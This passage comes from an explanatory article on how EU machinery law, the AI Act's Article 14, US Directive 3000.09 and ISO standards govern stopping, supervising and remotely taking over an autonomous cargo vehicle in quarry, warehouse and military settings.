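- move to a safe position and a safe state

The device may accept these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and protective devices such as person detectors are working. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

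The list does not include ordinary driving. If the cargo vehicle stops at a fallen tree, the supervisor may send it to a lay-by but may not use this function to steer it around the tree and on to its destination. It is doubtful whether the supervisor may even set a new waypoint, unless its purpose is to get the vehicle to safety. The regulation does not specify how the supervisor moves the vehicle, so a manufacturer could offer either a "go to the lay-by" button or a slow joystick mode. In both cases the vehicle must still perform its safety functions by itself, so the supervisor could not drive it through bushes that the collision guard had classified as an obstacle.

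Read literally, the condition about seeing the machine also applies to stopping, so a supervisor whose video had frozen could not stop the vehicle. That is very unlikely to be the intention. A sensible manufacturer would treat the supervisory function as inactive when video is lost and make the vehicle stop by itself.

The regulation relies mainly on the machine to protect people. An autonomous vehicle must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect nearby people, animals and other obstacles. It must do both if the risk assessment requires it. This makes sense because the vehicle's software can brake much sooner than a supervisor who first has to understand the situation.

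### When the supervisor becomes a driver

Joystick driving is legal, but the person doing it counts as a driver rather than a supervisor. The regulation defines a driver as an operator responsible for a machine's movement, who may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. One person could therefore supervise the cargo vehicle for most of the trip and become its driver at the tree, if the manufacturer provides a remote-control mode.

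In that mode, the vehicle must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if it receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or gets no validation signal within a specified time. The regulation doesn't set that time. The half-second timeout common in robot software would suit this mode far better than ArduPilot's 5-second default for a lost heartbeat.

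Controls that could cause dangerous movement must also return to neutral when the driver lets go, which favours a spring-loaded stick.

A machine whose modes need different protective measures or working procedures must have a mode selector that locks in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators. The selected mode overrides every other mode, but not the emergency stop. A control that could create a hazard must require a deliberate action. A manufacturer would struggle to defend a takeover that begins whenever someone knocks the joystick, and could much more easily justify a lockable mode switch combined with a dead-man switch.

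The rules require someone to deliberately use a control to restart a machine after any stop. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself, but only if this creates no hazard. For example, a vehicle must not drive off while a worker is reaching into its cargo bay. The machine also must not start unexpectedly when a communication link fails or is restored.

If a vehicle has several control positions, using one must block all controls at the others except the stop controls. Two people can therefore both stop the cargo vehicle, but only one can steer it at a time.

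The regulation also requires manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This rule is hard to reconcile with a cargo vehicle that stays safe only if someone watches its video all day for ditches it fails to detect. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must also communicate what they are going to do and why.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

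Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with this year's changes marked.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output, and to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar means.

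The word "or" means that a stop can be enough without a joystick, but the halt has to leave the system in a safe state. A button that stops the cargo vehicle wherever it is would not meet this requirement if the vehicle were on a railway crossing.

Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to most ground robots. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the second of the Act's two lists of product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products on that list, and Article 14 is not one of them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the move exempts machinery from the Act's technical obligations.

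The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the part of the Act containing Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The cargo vehicle will therefore probably face a similar duty under that regulation, although the exact wording hasn't been written yet.

The new requirements will cover high-risk AI that is either a safety component of a machine or the machine itself. Software that detects people and applies the brakes is a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm. Software that only looks for a faster route probably isn't, unless its failure would endanger someone.

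Article 14 will still apply directly to some robots because of what they are used for. One example is a patrol robot that identifies people from a distance by their faces. The main dates are:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus entered into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 applies to high-risk uses such as remote face identification |
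| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 applies to high-risk AI in products on the first list; deadline for the matching machinery rules |

In December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Even after these dates, a provider can keep selling a high-risk model that was already on the market, without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

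### Two different military exclusions

Both EU laws exclude military robots, the Machinery Regulation based on their design and the AI Act based on their use. The regulation excludes machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The Act excludes AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

If an army buys a standard civilian patrol robot with face identification to guard a base, the Machinery Regulation still covers the robot because its maker did not design it specially for an army. The AI Act does not cover the face identification while its use is exclusively military. If the army later lends the robot to the police for a football match, the Act can apply again.

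The Machinery Regulation does not cover a purpose-built military cargo vehicle, and the AI Act does not cover it while its use is exclusively military. The manufacturer may still follow the civilian rules voluntarily, and an army can require it to do so in the contract.

### US policy on driving and firing

The main US policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed vehicles that a person drives remotely. It doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, such as the cargo vehicle.

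US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive permits weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, although many of these need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. People often misread it as requiring a human to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

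According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon with autonomous functions must still take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

The directive calls for clear procedures for trained operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off. It also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

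Under a specific rule in the 2012 version, if the link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version counts degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures.

If the cargo vehicle had carried a machine gun and lost its link at 300 metres, the 2012 rule would have barred the gun from selecting a new target but allowed the vehicle to drive on to its delivery point or turn back.

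There are good reasons to treat driving and firing differently. A bad route usually takes seconds to become dangerous, and stopping the vehicle can still limit the damage, but a shot can't be undone. Firing also requires a legal judgement about whether the target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. The division isn't perfect, because a one-tonne vehicle can kill someone in a collision, and the route determines what a gun on board can hit. Still, it is workable, as DARPA's October test at Fort Knox showed.

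The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was therefore 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. No new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

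US allies use similarly broad language, which doesn't specify whether a vehicle needs a joystick. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, quotes Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draw up a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

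The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. If the experts choose a definition based on selecting and attacking targets, the rules could cover a gun on the cargo vehicle without affecting how the vehicle drives.

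### Standards for stopping and restarting

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are normally voluntary. But once the EU lists one as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements that standard covers.

The current edition of ISO 13850, from 2015, covers emergency stops. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every mode. It must stay in effect until someone resets it by hand, and the reset may only permit a restart, not cause one. The machine can cut power to its motors immediately or brake under power before cutting it. Braking under power is often better for a loaded vehicle because the motors can help slow it smoothly.

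The Machinery Regulation has nearly the same rules for emergency stops, but they don't apply to a vehicle's travelling function. The driver must instead have a main device for slowing down and stopping. Where safety requires it, there must also be an emergency device with a fully independent control, for use if the main one fails. The general emergency-stop rules would still apply to a motorised tipping bed on the cargo vehicle.

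Two further standards cover changing modes and restarting: ISO 17757 (2019) for autonomous machines in mining and earth-moving, and ISO 3691-4 (2023) for driverless industrial trucks. Broadly, both call for an authorised person to switch a machine into autonomous operation deliberately, so that it doesn't set off merely because somebody has stopped driving it. ISO 17757 also emphasises controlling who enters the autonomous zone, showing each machine's mode to people nearby, and stopping machines remotely.

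Under ISO 3691-4, how a truck may restart depends on why it stopped. After an emergency stop, someone must reset it by hand. After stopping for a person in its path, it may restart by itself once the way is clear. Automatic restart is reasonable in a busy warehouse, where people might cross the truck's path 30 times an hour. A worker who had to press a button each time would be interrupted often and would develop a strong habit of pressing it without looking.

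### The cargo vehicle in a quarry, a warehouse and an army

Suppose a European quarry buys the cargo vehicle in February 2027 to carry tools along a 600-metre track. When the vehicle drives autonomously, its supervisor must be able to stop it remotely, and it must detect people or operate in a protected zone. The quarry doesn't need a joystick, but without one it may have to send somebody out whenever the vehicle gets stuck. If the vehicle has a remote-driving mode, it must stop automatically when the validation signal fails.

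The same regulation applies in a warehouse, but ISO 3691-4 is the more relevant standard. The vehicle can stop for a passing worker and then continue by itself. If a worker presses the emergency stop because a crate is slipping off, the vehicle must stay still until someone resets it. A joystick might help free a vehicle wedged between two shelves, but a worker standing beside it could also free it with a hand-held control.

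None of these texts requires a stop or a joystick takeover for a purpose-built, unarmed vehicle in a European army. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover such a vehicle in the US Army either. Armies' own safety procedures and contracts still apply. The US Army's 2011 profile for operator control units, for example, recommended a covered emergency-stop switch.

| Use of the vehicle | Is a stop required? | Is a joystick takeover required? |
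|---|---|---|
| Quarry, autonomous | Yes, for the remote supervisor | No |
| Quarry, remote driving | Yes, including an automatic stop if the validation signal fails | No, the operator is already driving |
| Warehouse, autonomous | Yes, and the vehicle or its zone must also protect people | No |
| Army, unarmed and purpose-built | Not by these texts | No |
| US Army, armed | Operators must be able to deactivate the weapon's functions; the directive has no separate rule for stopping the wheels | No |

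An army that wants operators to be able to steer around a fallen tree must therefore require this ability in the contract. "The operator can take over at any time" would be too vague, because a joystick that works only after the vehicle has fully stopped, like the one at Fort Bliss, could satisfy it. The contract should state whether a takeover must work while the vehicle is moving, up to what speed and radio delay, and what the vehicle does when the operator lets go.
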